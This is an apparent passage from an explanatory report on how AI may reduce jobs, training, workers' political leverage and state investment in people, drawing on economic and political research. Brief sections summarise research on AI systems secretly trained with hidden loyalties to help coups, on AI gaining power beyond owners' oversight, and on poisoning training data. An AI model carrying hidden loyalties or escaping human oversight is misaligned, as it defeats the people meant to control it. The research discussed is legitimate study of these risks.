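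Fear of AI is one of several possible causes of the autumn 2025 decline. Michigan Public (2026) attributes part of it to federal policies that made student visas harder to get, after several years when international graduate student numbers had grown by about half. The visa policies explain the losses in master's programmes better than those among undergraduates, most of whom are American. A researcher at the Clearinghouse told the station that AI had also influenced students' choices.

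Some students may have moved towards AI. The National Student Clearinghouse found that students were staying in science and technology but choosing applied, data-focused and health-related programmes over traditional computer science. Those who switch to data analysis may expect AI to create work. Others may be responding only to technology companies hiring fewer graduates, whatever the reason. Enrolment in computer science also fell sharply after the dot-com crash of 2000, long before chatbots could have been the reason.

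Mathematics shows the effect of belief more clearly. For *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), three researchers at MIT, surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Universities can't have changed their demand for mathematicians that much in so short a time, but AI had become able to do more mathematics. Almost all the respondents answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results.

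The survey may exaggerate how worried people are, since worried people have more reason to fill in a questionnaire about AI. The answers may also reflect other problems, because academic jobs in mathematics were already scarce and the cancellation of federal research grants has hurt American universities. A lower chance of staying also doesn't mean that anyone has left. Still, the respondents have spent years learning a skill and are reconsidering before any employer has told them to, and some of them may be right to do so.

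### Employers who changed their minds

Employers have also overestimated AI and had to change their plans. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in early 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, later said that the company had stopped hiring. In May 2025 he told Bloomberg that Klarna had focused too much on cost, which lowered quality, and that it was recruiting people for customer service again. Klarna had been preparing to sell shares to the public during this period, which gave it a reason to impress investors.

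In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 customer service jobs because a new voice bot had reduced the number of calls. The employees' union replied that calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. The overtime was a clear sign that the bot had not replaced the workers. In August the bank apologised, admitted that the jobs were not redundant, and let the employees keep them.

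These cases show that managers can misjudge AI badly, but not how often they do. Failed replacements get more news coverage than successful ones, and nobody has a reliable count of either. Klarna's reversal was only partial, because it kept its AI assistant and used people alongside it. Both companies were using the AI of 2024 and 2025, and newer systems might have worked well enough.

### What can be undone

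It helped that both companies found out quickly, because customers complain about bad service within days. Their decisions were also easy to reverse, since thousands of people can learn to answer a bank's phones within months and a company can easily end a hiring freeze.

The people employers turned away during the hiring freeze are harder to compensate. Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz (2012) followed Canadian graduates over many years and found that those who left university in a recession started on about 9% less pay and took roughly ten years to catch up. Graduates shut out by a mistaken belief about AI might recover at a similar pace, provided the belief passes, as recessions do.

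Enrolment can recover too. In United States computer science departments, it fell after the dot-com crash but eventually rose well above its earlier level. But a student who starts a four-year degree in 2026 is guessing what employers will want in 2030, and if employers are short of programmers then, students who enrol in response will not graduate until 2034.

The loss that takes longest to repair is a missing cohort of trainees in a profession that takes years to learn. Suppose a profession takes on 100 trainees a year, who become experts after eight years and retire forty years after they start training. It has 3,200 experts at any time. If employers then take on no new trainees for five years, the number of experts stays at 3,200 for the first eight years, and the decision looks harmless. Over the next five years, the number falls to 2,700. Unless later intakes are larger, it stays there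 for more than 25 years, until the missing people would have retired. Employers can enlarge those intakes, but only to the number of trainees the remaining experts have time to teach.

Some knowledge disappears when nobody learns it in time. In the 2000s the United States needed to make more Fogbank, a classified material used in its nuclear warheads, and discovered that it no longer knew how. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that few records of the process had survived and that almost all the staff who understood it had retired or left. The government recovered the method after years of delay and tens of millions of dollars, but most employers would have given up or bought a machine.

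Training too few people is a worse mistake than training too many. If AI becomes good enough to fill gaps in expertise before they hurt anyone, employers will have wasted $20,000 on each extra claims handler they trained. But if they train too few, they may be short of experts for decades. That is a good argument for continuing to train some people even if AI will probably replace them. However, no single employer has much reason to pay for this training, and a nineteen-year-old has even less reason to spend four years on a degree just to protect an industry from a possible shortage.

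## Why states and employers might invest less in people

Governments pay for much of the education that employers won't, partly because people who learn more tend to earn more and pay more tax. If AI produced most of a country's income, that financial reason would weaken. A government's reasons for keeping workers healthy and listening to their complaints might weaken too.

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue that, as the need for human labour declines, people could lose influence over every large institution without anyone intending it. They call this gradual disempowerment. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues more narrowly that governments and companies that live on income from AI would lose their reasons to invest in people, as some oil states have.

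### Influence through choice and through dependence

Kulveit and colleagues build their case from six claims. The first is that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well but don't do so automatically. For example, people have sold slaves in markets, and governments have seized their own citizens' property.

The paper's second claim is that two things keep these institutions useful to people. One is deliberate choice, such as voting, striking, boycotting a company or choosing one shop over another. The other is dependence. An economy that runs on human labour and thought has to keep people fed, trained and fairly willing to work, whether or not anyone votes for that. A commuter can buy a coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas want wages, and those workers can buy things because somebody needs their work. The paper argues that dependence is easy to overlook because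 no society has ever been without it.

The third claim is that AI would weaken both the dependence of states and employers on people and the influence people have through deliberate choices. Replacing human labour and thought would remove the dependence directly. It would also reduce people's influence, since a strike achieves little if the cranes can run without the strikers, as does a boycott by people with hardly any money.

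Fourth, some institutions already reward things that are bad for people, and AI would pursue those rewards more effectively. A social media company might profit from keeping teenagers awake at night. Today it needs engineers to work out how, and some of them object or resign. An AI system could try far more designs and might not object.

The last two claims are that losses of influence spread from one institution to another, and that these losses could leave people unable to control resources or affect what happens to them, perhaps even unable to feed themselves. Kulveit and colleagues call institutions that have reached this point "misaligned", even if every AI system inside them does what its owner asked.

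### Relative and absolute disempowerment

About 60% of US national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output, so people mostly make things for other people. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways this could end.

In relative disempowerment, people stay well off but control a shrinking share of the economy. Suppose output is 100 and ordinary households spend 70 of it. Decades later, output is 1,000 and they spend 140. They can buy twice as much, but their share of spending has fallen from 70% to 14%, and companies would mostly build for whoever spends the other 860.

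In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get the necessities of life in an economy that looks rich. If demand from data centres for land and electricity helps push housing and food prices up fivefold, households whose spending has only doubled are worse off than before. Entertainment might meanwhile be almost free.

If the 860 belongs to human shareholders, the economy still serves human wishes, though those of far fewer people, and the problem is extreme inequality. Kulveit and colleagues think that much of the power could pass to AI systems instead, because they would make too many decisions too quickly for owners to oversee, and because some systems might in effect own themselves. That possibility is more speculative, and Drago and Laine's argument requires only the first one, in which a few rich owners could keep a whole economy busy with colonising Mars or protecting their own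 position.

#### The state

States have depended on people as taxpayers, soldiers, and officials. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that this dependence pushed states to become more inclusive and responsive. Even authoritarian governments had to educate people if they wanted growth. The governments of South Korea and Taiwan did so, and both countries were democracies about two generations later.

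According to the paper, governments might replace officials with AI because it may be cheaper, because a rival state may already have done so, and because an AI system that stays under control doesn't take bribes or build a faction. Crime could fall and public services could improve, and elections would still take place. But ministers might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing laws mean, and voters who disliked a decision would find it hard to tell who had made it. In the most extreme version, citizens can neither understand nor contest the rules they live under.

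#### Culture

Ideas have also depended on people, since an ideology that destroys the communities holding it tends to disappear with them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this has limited how harmful a culture can become. If AI systems write, recommend and discuss most of what circulates, an idea could spread because it suits those systems, regardless of its effect on people.

Their early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and later models were trained on the text. Models from other companies can now adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, but the character spread partly because machines reproduce it easily.

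The paper compares relative disempowerment in culture to the situation of Indigenous peoples in North America. Their artists have better tools and larger audiences than ever, yet their cultures have little influence on the states around them.

Of the three areas, culture is the least connected to jobs. People could go on making their own songs and jokes after losing their jobs, or leave the songs to machines while still employed.

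#### How one loss leads to another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one institution to correct another only moves the burden. If AI takes people's wages, the state can tax the AI companies and pay everyone an income. But a government that no longer relies on taxing its citizens' work has less reason to keep them productive and cooperative, and they have to stay on good terms with it because they live on its payments. Asking the state to protect culture from AI creates a similar problem, because officials would then decide what people may read. Companies can also use their money to shape policy before anyone corrects them, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

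The reply about payments is correct but incomplete, because the form of the payment makes a large difference. A minister who can cancel one troublemaker's benefits has much more power than one who can only change a payment that every voter receives.

### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine start from the view that powerful organisations care about ordinary people because people bring in money, through taxes or profits, and can threaten an organisation's hold on power, through votes or revolt. A state that relies on taxing its people's work therefore tends to build schools, roads and reliable courts, and to let people speak freely and start businesses. All of this raises what people produce and gives them the means to ask for more.

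If most government revenue came from AI companies, a better-educated population would add little to it, so a government that cared only about revenue would spend less on education. It would also have less reason to fund hospitals that return patients to work, or to protect rights that attract skilled people. Worse-educated people would then earn less, which would give the government even less reason to invest in them and make them less able to object.

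Drago and Laine argue that governments would lose their incentive to pay for schools even if parents always wanted human teachers for their children. They also expect the intelligence curse to be stronger than the resource curse in oil states. Oil states have a reason to develop other industries because oil runs out, and they need people to pump and guard it. AI keeps improving and could eventually staff the ministries and the army.

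#### Pyramid replacement

Employers have invested in people for similar reasons. Technology companies have offered free meals and laundry because an unhappy programmer could leave for a competitor. Drago and Laine describe how large office-based firms might no longer need to make such investments, in a process they call pyramid replacement. The pyramid is the firm's organisation chart, with many juniors at the bottom and a few executives at the top.

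At first, AI does entry-level work cheaply, and firms hire fewer beginners. As AI improves, firms stop entry-level hiring and hire fewer people for the next layer up. They then have more juniors than they can use, but are reluctant to dismiss them until a recession or a bad quarter gives them a reason. Middle managers go next, as AI learns to handle longer pieces of work. Eventually only the top executives remain, directing AI systems, and the boards of a few firms replace them with AI too. Competition drives each step. In a hypothetical example, an AI system does a junior's work for $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the junior costs, and a firm that keeps its juniors out of kindness loses to a competitor that replaces them.

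Drago and Laine caution that regulation, unions or sceptical bosses could slow the process, and that professions that depend on prestige or personal contact would resist it at senior levels. They also caution that small firms have less clearly defined jobs. They call the last stage their most speculative, and accept that people may keep an advantage in long-range planning, taste and local knowledge.

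The predicted first stage fits the hiring data from the United States and France reasonably well, but the data would look the same if AI got no further than the bottom layer.

### A tax example

A state could become richer while depending less on its workers. Suppose the government taxes labour income at 30% and capital income at 20%. The first column below shows a country before AI. In the second, output has doubled and the labour share has fallen to 10%. In the third, the labour share is also 10%, but output has grown sixfold.

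| | Before AI | Output doubles | Output grows sixfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 200 | 600 |
| Labour share | 60% | 10% | 10% |
| Total wages | 60 | 20 | 60 |
| Tax from labour | 18 | 6 | 18 |
| Tax from capital | 8 | 36 | 108 |
| Total revenue | 26 | 42 | 126 |
| Part of revenue that comes from labour | 69% | 14% | 14% |

When output doubles, revenue rises from 26 to 42 even though wages fall by two-thirds. A general strike would have threatened 69% of the government's income before AI and would threaten 14% afterwards. The 14% figure depends only on the tax rates and the labour share, so it is the same in the third column, where workers earn as much as they did before AI.

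The incentive to pay for schools changes differently. Suppose a school programme costs 1 and raises total wages by 10%. Before AI, it brings in 1.8 in extra tax and pays for itself. When wages have fallen to 20, it brings in only 0.6, so a government that cared only about revenue would close it. In the third column, the programme brings in 1.8 again, and the government would keep it open unless it had to choose between the programme and something more profitable, such as a power station for data centres.

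A fall in labour's share of income is enough to take away workers' leverage, but it doesn't by itself make them a bad investment. They become one only if wages fall in absolute terms or other investments outcompete schools for funding.

The example leaves out sales taxes, which most governments also collect. Ordinary households would still pay these, but if the households lived on government payments, the government would only be getting some of its own money back.

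Drago and Laine suggest watching for this shift in public accounts. In 2022, corporate taxes provided 11.5% of revenue in the average member state of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Drago and Laine put oil's share at about 30% of the Norwegian state's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. If rich countries began to rely on AI companies for revenue as these states rely on oil, the curse would be taking hold.

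### When a ruler can do without soldiers

A ruler also needs people to carry out orders, and they can refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners seized power in Moscow and ordered special forces to storm the Russian parliament. The troops refused, and the coup collapsed by its third day.

Kulveit and colleagues point out that relying on human soldiers and police restrains governments even when nobody mutinies. Soldiers and police have families, so a government that treats the population too badly risks losing the people who protect it. AI could weaken this restraint by monitoring far more people than human agents can and by operating weapons without human crews.

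The number of soldiers a ruler needs has long affected how widely power is shared. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine cite research on ancient warfare. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could fight with it, and that elite ruled. Iron was common enough to arm large numbers of infantry, and as it spread, power became less concentrated and economic inequality fell. Swedish campaigners for the vote made a similar connection around 1900 with the slogan "one man, one vote, one gun". Autonomous weapons could have the opposite effect, concentrating power by reducing the number of soldiers a ruler needs.

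The fullest treatment of this danger is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought. They argue that AI could replace the many helpers that coups have always needed. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey no one else. Someone inside an AI company could secretly train a system to serve them, and that hidden loyalty could pass to later systems if AI helps to build them. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan, hack and design weapons while everyone else fell behind.

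The three researchers want developers to train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders check models for hidden loyalties, and give several independent bodies access to the strongest systems. These measures target people who would misuse AI to seize power, so they would do little about gradual disempowerment, in which nobody is plotting.

Replacing a country's soldiers would take much less automation than replacing its whole workforce. Britain has more than 33 million people in work but fewer than 200,000 in its regular armed forces. A ruler could stop needing soldiers while still needing almost everyone else, or the other way round.

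| | The state needs people to enforce its orders | Machines can enforce its orders |
|---|---|---|
| **The state needs income from people's work** | Most countries today | Crackdowns are easy to order, but strikes and emigration still cost the state money |
| **The state can live on other income** | Oil autocracies | People can threaten neither the state's income nor its control |

It is hard to predict which need will disappear first. Drago and Laine expect capable robots to arrive later than AI that can do office work, which suggests that a government could automate surveillance and paperwork well before it could automate riot police.

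### What oil states show

No state has yet relied mainly on income from AI, so most of the evidence comes from rentier states, which get most of their income from a resource rather than from taxing their people's work. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) tested whether such states are less democratic, using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and a democracy score from 0 to 10. He estimated that a country as reliant on oil exports as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait was in 1995 would score about 1.5 points lower because of its oil. The estimate controls for income, the size of the Muslim population and how democratic the country had been five years earlier.

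Three explanations seemed plausible for oil's harmful effect on democracy. A government with oil money can keep taxes low and hand out favours, so people demand less of it. It can also afford more police and soldiers. And because oil needs few workers, a country can get rich without the schooling and specialised jobs that help people to organise and bargain. This last explanation is closest to the worry about AI. Farming employs many more people than oil, and exports of food and other farm products showed no harmful effect on democracy. But farm exports also bring governments much less money, so this comparison can't separate the effect of employment from that of revenue.

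Oil did the most damage to democracy in poor countries. Ross calculated the effect of finding a field that produced $10 billion of oil a year in a country of twenty million people. The country's democracy score would fall by 0.93 points if its initial income were $800 a head, but by only 0.16 if it were $8,000. In rich democracies such as Norway and Britain, large discoveries had no visible effect.

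#### Haber and Menaldo's challenge

Oil states might differ from others for reasons unrelated to oil. Economists can address this by comparing each country with its own past, a method called fixed effects. Ross reported in a footnote that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant when he used this method. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo applied it to data going back to 1800 and found no sign that oil made countries less democratic.

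Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that both sides were partly right. They found no strong evidence of a curse until the 1970s, but a pronounced one since about 1980. Between 1940 and 1980, non-democracies with significant oil became democratic at almost the same rate as those without it. After 1980, those without it became democratic more than twice as often. Lall reran the analysis after filling in missing data and sided with Andersen and Ross.

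Their explanation is that oil profits in poorer countries began going to the rulers. Before the 1970s, a few foreign companies kept most of those profits. Then governments nationalised the industry or forced better contracts on the companies.

A country whose insurers and banks rent AI from American companies loses taxes on wages, while most of the profits arise abroad. Its government would be short of money, unlike Saudi Arabia's, and might need its remaining taxpayers more than ever. The intelligence curse in its pure form threatens countries that can tax the AI companies, which at present means the United States, China and perhaps a few others that host data centres or make chips.

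#### Autocracies and democracies

Ross (2015) reviewed the research on oil and politics in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* and found that most of it supports the claim that oil keeps autocracies in power. Between 1960 and 2008, no autocracy with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico successfully became a democracy. It is much less clear whether oil weakens existing democracies. Some studies find that it stabilises them, others find no effect, and a few find that it helps rich democracies and harms weak ones.

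Countries seem to become more democratic when their oil production declines. In *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022) studied 36 countries whose production had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Fifteen years after the peak, their democracy scores were about 9 percentage points above the general trend among these countries. Government revenue fell soon after the peak, while protests for democracy became more common and elections more competitive. The timing makes this some of the best evidence that the source of a state's money affects how it treats people, although other events in the same years could explain the change.

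Smith and Waldner, however, argue in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that the curse is almost entirely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and that it disappears from the data once they correct for how the smallest of those states came to survive as separate countries. Elsewhere the record is mixed. Oil money arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela, and both Indonesia and Mexico, major producers with long-lived authoritarian governments, became democracies around the end of the last century.

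Even similar autocracies have treated their people very differently. *The Intelligence Curse* includes a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, and one man then ruled each of them for decades. Each had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 a head between 1995 and 2014. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths among young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea.

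Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share oil money when they fear a revolt, as Oman's rulers did. Drago and Laine reply that such rulers can stop sharing once they no longer fear one, and that AI surveillance and cheap drones could remove that fear.

#### Norway

Norway is the usual counterexample. According to *The Intelligence Curse*, its oil investment fund was worth over $1.7 trillion in 2025, more than $300,000 per Norwegian, and the country ranks second in the world on the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy. Drago and Laine credit good government, but doubt that many countries could copy Norway, which had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials and an inquisitive press.

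However, Norway is a weaker test than either side tends to assume. Drago and Laine list it among states that get most of their earnings from resources, but by their figure oil supplies about 30% of the Norwegian state's revenue. The government still depends on people's work for much of the rest. Norway shows that a good democracy can handle a windfall, but it has never had to manage without its workers, whereas the state in the tax example almost could.

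### Whether votes, courts and property would last

In a democracy, people who have lost their jobs can still vote for a government that will tax AI and share the proceeds. Courts can enforce their rights, and many of these people own shares through a pension fund. These protections might outlast the economic need for their labour.

The treatment of pensioners is encouraging evidence that states will support people whose labour they don't need. Most pensioners no longer work, yet rich countries' governments on average spend more on pensions than on schools. Pensioners vote in large numbers, and younger voters have reason to support them because they have parents and expect to grow old themselves. But pensioners have always lived in societies that needed most other adults to work, so nobody knows how a state would treat its people if it needed hardly any of them to work.

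Earlier democracies were less generous to people who depended on the state. Until 1918, a British man who received poor relief could lose his right to vote. The reform that abolished this rule also gave the vote to almost all men, near the end of a war for which Britain had needed millions of them as soldiers and munitions workers.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) that the rich in nineteenth-century Europe gave the poor the vote to avoid revolution. The poor were sometimes organised enough to threaten one. The rich could promise them higher spending, but everyone knew that the threat would pass and that the rich could then break the promise. Giving the poor the vote was a promise much harder to break. Britain's prime minister, Earl Grey, defended the Reform Act of 1832 in roughly these terms, telling Parliament that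 he wanted reform to prevent revolution.

Other historians and economists stress different motives for extending the vote. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argued in 2004 that part of Britain's elite wanted a wider electorate because politicians would then spend less on favours and more on things like clean water. New Zealand's women won the vote in 1893, though nobody feared they would start a revolution.

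Acemoglu and Robinson's theory supports both sides of the argument about AI. It implies that ordinary people got the vote because they were dangerous to ignore, but also that the vote was valuable because it would still protect them once they were no longer dangerous. In their later work, however, a rich minority may try to overthrow a democracy if the taxes it faces are high enough and a coup is easy enough. Concentrated AI wealth would lead to higher taxes on the rich, since voters without wages would want to tax it heavily, and obedient machines could make a coup easier.

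Property is secure only while courts and police enforce ownership. Owners can also lose influence without having their property confiscated. Kulveit and colleagues cite England's landed aristocrats, who kept their estates through the Industrial Revolution but lost power to entrepreneurs whose wealth was growing faster.

International competition could put pressure even on a government that wanted to share the gains from AI. Drago and Laine worry that a country that taxed AI to pay its citizens a basic income would fall behind one that invested the money in more AI. This argument is most persuasive for countries that fear attack. Otherwise, a rich country can grow a little more slowly than its neighbour for a long time, and in the tax example the state has 16 more to spend than before.

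People are best placed to secure a share of AI's income while their government still needs their work, so when they secure it may matter more than how strong any one institution is. In 1963, for example, six years before drillers found the first big field, Norway declared that any oil under its part of the North Sea belonged to the state.

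## How job loss can lead to unrest and political conflict

People may resist before they have lost their influence. In August 1830, farm labourers in Kent began to smash the threshing machines that had replaced their winter work, and riots soon spread across much of England. Most job losses have not led to anything like this, because job loss leads to unrest only if several other things go wrong as well.

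### The steps from job loss to unrest

The most obvious step from job loss to unrest is a loss of income, which governments can do a lot to prevent. US unemployment reached nearly 15% in April 2020, but government payments were so large that poverty fell that year by the Census Bureau measure that counts them. A new job with similar pay prevents the loss of income even better than such payments do.

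Money doesn't necessarily replace the status that came with a job. A claims handler who spent fifteen years learning to spot false claims and now delivers parcels might earn almost as much and still feel demoted. *We Were the Robots* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2019) cites research on how factory workers lost status as their jobs became scarcer and society came to value hard work less and knowledge more. AI might do something similar to people whose status rests on knowledge.

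People unhappy about job losses also look for someone to blame, and they may not blame automation. Anelli and colleagues note that voters struggle to separate the effects of automation from those of foreign trade. In an experiment they describe, people who had to choose workers to lay off picked more immigrants when the reason was automation than when it was a "company restructuring". Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that whether AI really caused a layoff matters less than whom the public holds responsible. An employer who attributes ordinary job cuts to AI to impress shareholders may therefore turn people against AI.

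For anger to lead to unrest, people also have to act together, which is hard. When the textile factory in the Austrian village of Marienthal closed around 1930, the sociologist Marie Jahoda and her colleagues found mostly resignation. The villagers had far more free time, but they borrowed fewer library books and took less part in politics. The school leavers whom the insurance firm never hired are even less able to organise, because they have never met and have no workplace where they could strike.

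The last step is the state's response. A government can offer protesters work, benefits or political rights, which may end the protest. It can also send in troops, which may end the protest or lead more people to join it.

### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) studied the "Captain Swing" riots in England in 1830–32, named after their mythical leader. The riots involved more than 3,000 cases of arson, looting, machine-breaking and attacks on the authorities. Threshing, or beating grain loose from its husks, had provided up to half of a labourer's winter income. A horse-powered machine let each worker thresh about five times as much. Winter unemployment was about two percentage points higher where the machines had spread, while summer unemployment was no different.

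Caprettini and Voth located the machines through newspaper advertisements and farming surveys, and compared 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 13.6% of the parishes with no recorded machine and in 26.1% of those with one. This difference alone doesn't prove that the machines caused riots. For example, farmers may have avoided buying machines where labourers were already restless, which would make the effect look smaller than it was.

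The two economists also used soil type to test whether threshing machines caused the riots. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Soil type has no other obvious effect on riots, and parishes with lighter soil had not been more violent before 1830. But they had more machines and, from 1830, more riots. This is strong evidence that machines caused some of the unrest.

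The size of the effect is less certain. The soil method gives about 6.5 extra riots per machine, while the simpler comparison gives fewer than 0.4. But the 6.5 figure counts only recorded machines, and the records are incomplete. Only 36 of the 320 parishes where rioters attacked threshing machines had appeared in the advertisements. If the records missed eight out of nine machines everywhere, the effect would be about 0.7 extra riots per actual machine.

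Machines seem to have led to less rioting where labourers could find other work. In the half of the parishes closest to manufacturing towns, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land on which labourers used to keep a cow or a few sheep. Caprettini and Voth call these two results suggestive, because the soil method doesn't work well in the smaller samples.

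A poor harvest and news of revolutions in France and Belgium also contributed. Even so, nearly three-quarters of the parishes with a recorded machine had no riot.

### Industrial robots and the radical right

Most people who lose work to machines today can vote, unlike almost all of the Swing rioters, so their anger may appear in election results first. *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021) looked for this effect in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015.

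The researchers estimated which jobs each person would probably have had before the robots came, rather than using their current jobs. A man who would once have worked in a car factory may be driving a taxi because robots took the factory jobs, and his current job would make him look unaffected. The researchers combined these estimates with how easily machines could do those jobs and how quickly the country was installing robots.

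The more exposed people were, the more they supported the radical right. Support was 3.5 percentage points higher for a person at the 75th percentile of exposure than for one at the 25th, according to Bocconi University, where the three researchers worked. That is a large difference, since average support for these parties was about 5%. It remained after the researchers accounted for other reasons for supporting the radical right, such as hostility to immigration. More exposed people were also less satisfied with democracy.

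In 2019, Anelli and colleagues found that left-wing parties did not gain votes from automation, and that the mainstream left if anything lost them, even though workers at risk from automation tend to want more redistribution. They suggest that voters had stopped believing promises of compensation from governments short of money, and that automation had weakened the trade unions that used to connect factory workers with the left. Radical-right parties offered a general promise of protection and a return to a time of steady jobs.

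These explanations are plausible, though the voting figures can't show which is right. If the same thing happened with AI, job losses might change a country's immigration policy without helping the people who had lost their jobs.

### Chinese imports and American elections

Imports, like machines, can take away people's work quickly. China's share of the world's manufacturing exports rose from 4.8% in 2000 to 15.1% in 2010. In *Importing Political Polarization?*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020) compared American districts whose industries competed with these imports to districts whose industries did not. To separate the effect of imports from that of changes in American demand, they used only the import growth that came from China's increasing ability to export.

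Between 2002 and 2010, the probability of electing a Republican to Congress rose by 11.8 percentage points more in a heavily exposed district than in a lightly exposed one (again comparing the 75th percentile with the 25th), and turnout rose by 2.6 points more. Yet the Republican share of the vote showed no clear change. The likely explanation is that Republicans gained votes where the contest was close. A party that goes from 49% to 51% of the vote in one district and from 70% to 66% in another has lost votes overall but gained a seat.

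Exposed districts with a white majority became more likely to elect conservative Republicans, while those with a non-white majority became more likely to elect liberal Democrats. Moderate Democrats became less likely to win in both. Campaign donations from the left and the right grew, but those from moderates did not clearly increase. Autor and colleagues call their evidence "strong though not definitive", and several estimates are only just statistically significant.

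In presidential elections, heavy exposure to Chinese imports raised the Republican share of the vote by about 0.9 percentage points between 2000 and 2008. The same economists calculated that if Chinese competition had grown half as much, Hillary Clinton would have won Pennsylvania, Wisconsin and Michigan in 2016, which would have given her the presidency. This assumes that imports affected the election only through local vote shares, which they acknowledge is restrictive.

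Exposure to imports had little effect on which party won seats in Congress until 2010, by which time most of the growth in imports was over. A few calm elections after AI begins to displace workers would therefore be poor evidence that voters had accepted the job losses.

### Would office workers react the same way?

AI reaches educated office workers first, and their situation differs from that of the Swing rioters in almost every respect.

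| | Farm labourers in 1830 | Office workers in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What they are losing | Up to half of their winter income | Mainly openings for beginners |
| Other work | Little, except near manufacturing towns | Usually available while unemployment is low |
| Public support | Poor relief, already under strain | Unemployment benefits, though often not for people who have never had a job |
| Where they live | Close together in farming villages | Spread across many cities |
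| Political rights | Hardly any could vote | Nearly all citizens can vote |

Most of these differences make riots less likely. Caprettini and Voth stress that threshing machines quickly destroyed a main source of income and created no new skilled jobs, whereas later technologies have usually spread more gradually. Autor and colleagues think imports provoked a strong reaction because the losses fell on particular factory towns, while technology has also affected rich cities. Unrest could become more likely if AI replaced experienced staff quickly, especially in towns that depend on a few call centres or insurance offices.

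The threat of job loss seems to affect the politics of educated people too. Knotz's *Technological vulnerability among the higher-educated* used a survey of people in 27 mostly rich countries who were working or wanted to work. They were asked how likely it was that a robot, software or AI would replace their job within five years. Graduates who thought this likely were more inclined than other graduates to vote for the populist right and less inclined to vote for the left. Their views on welfare and other social policies explained only a small part of the difference.

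The interviews ended just before the release of ChatGPT, so they record an older and vaguer fear of losing work. They also can't establish whether that fear came before or after distrust of the main parties. A pessimistic person might have both without either causing the other.

Jedlička thinks skilled professionals may be better placed to organise than the workers whom earlier machines displaced. That is probably true of those who still have jobs, such as a translator with twenty years' experience who has colleagues, a professional association and clients who would notice a strike. A graduate who can't find a first translation job has none of these.

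AI may also leave governments better able to compensate people who lose their jobs than import competition did. Italo Colantone, one of the economists who studied robots and voting, told Bocconi University that import competition had sent whole industrial districts into decline, whereas firms that adopt robots tend to be successful. In principle, their profits can fund redistribution. With AI, only countries that can tax those profits can use them this way.

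### Opinion and action in 2025 and 2026

The Gallup survey of September 2026 found that fear of losing work to machines has become more common. But people who tell a pollster they are worried may not go on to strike or riot, since strikers lose wages and rioters can go to prison.

Fear of automation may not change people's opinions about policy. In three survey experiments reported in *No Rage Against the Machines* (2019), the political scientist Baobao Zhang told American workers how automation threatened jobs. The workers became more convinced of the threat, but their views on welfare, immigration and trade stayed the same. The experiments predate ChatGPT, and reading about a threat is different from seeing a colleague lose their job. Still, they give us reason not to assume that frightened people will demand any particular remedy.

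Jedlička lists hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage AI by poisoning its training data, and the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike as actions people have taken over AI. The hunger strikers and saboteurs wanted to stop the development of the most advanced AI, which is a different aim from protecting a job.

The strikes over work have been more successful. Hollywood's writers struck for 148 days over pay and AI, and won a contract that bars studios from requiring them to use AI. Video game performers struck from July 2024 to June 2025, largely over AI, and won a rule that studios must get their consent before making digital copies of their voices or movements. Employers still needed both groups' skills, so the strikes cost them money.

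AI was also a newly prominent issue in the US midterm elections of November 2026, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), candidates from both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that they blamed on data centres. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), by the publication Transformer, concluded that AI had probably decided few contests apart from some local races and ballot measures. It added that candidates' positions on AI may still matter, because campaign groups funded by the AI industry did badly and those favouring stricter safety rules did well.

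The midterms are therefore evidence that politicians expect voters to care about AI, but only weak evidence of how much voters fear losing their jobs, because a voter angry about an electricity bill could have supported the same candidate as one afraid of losing a job. Experience with Chinese imports also suggests that any large effect of job losses on elections would come later.

### Jedlička's critique

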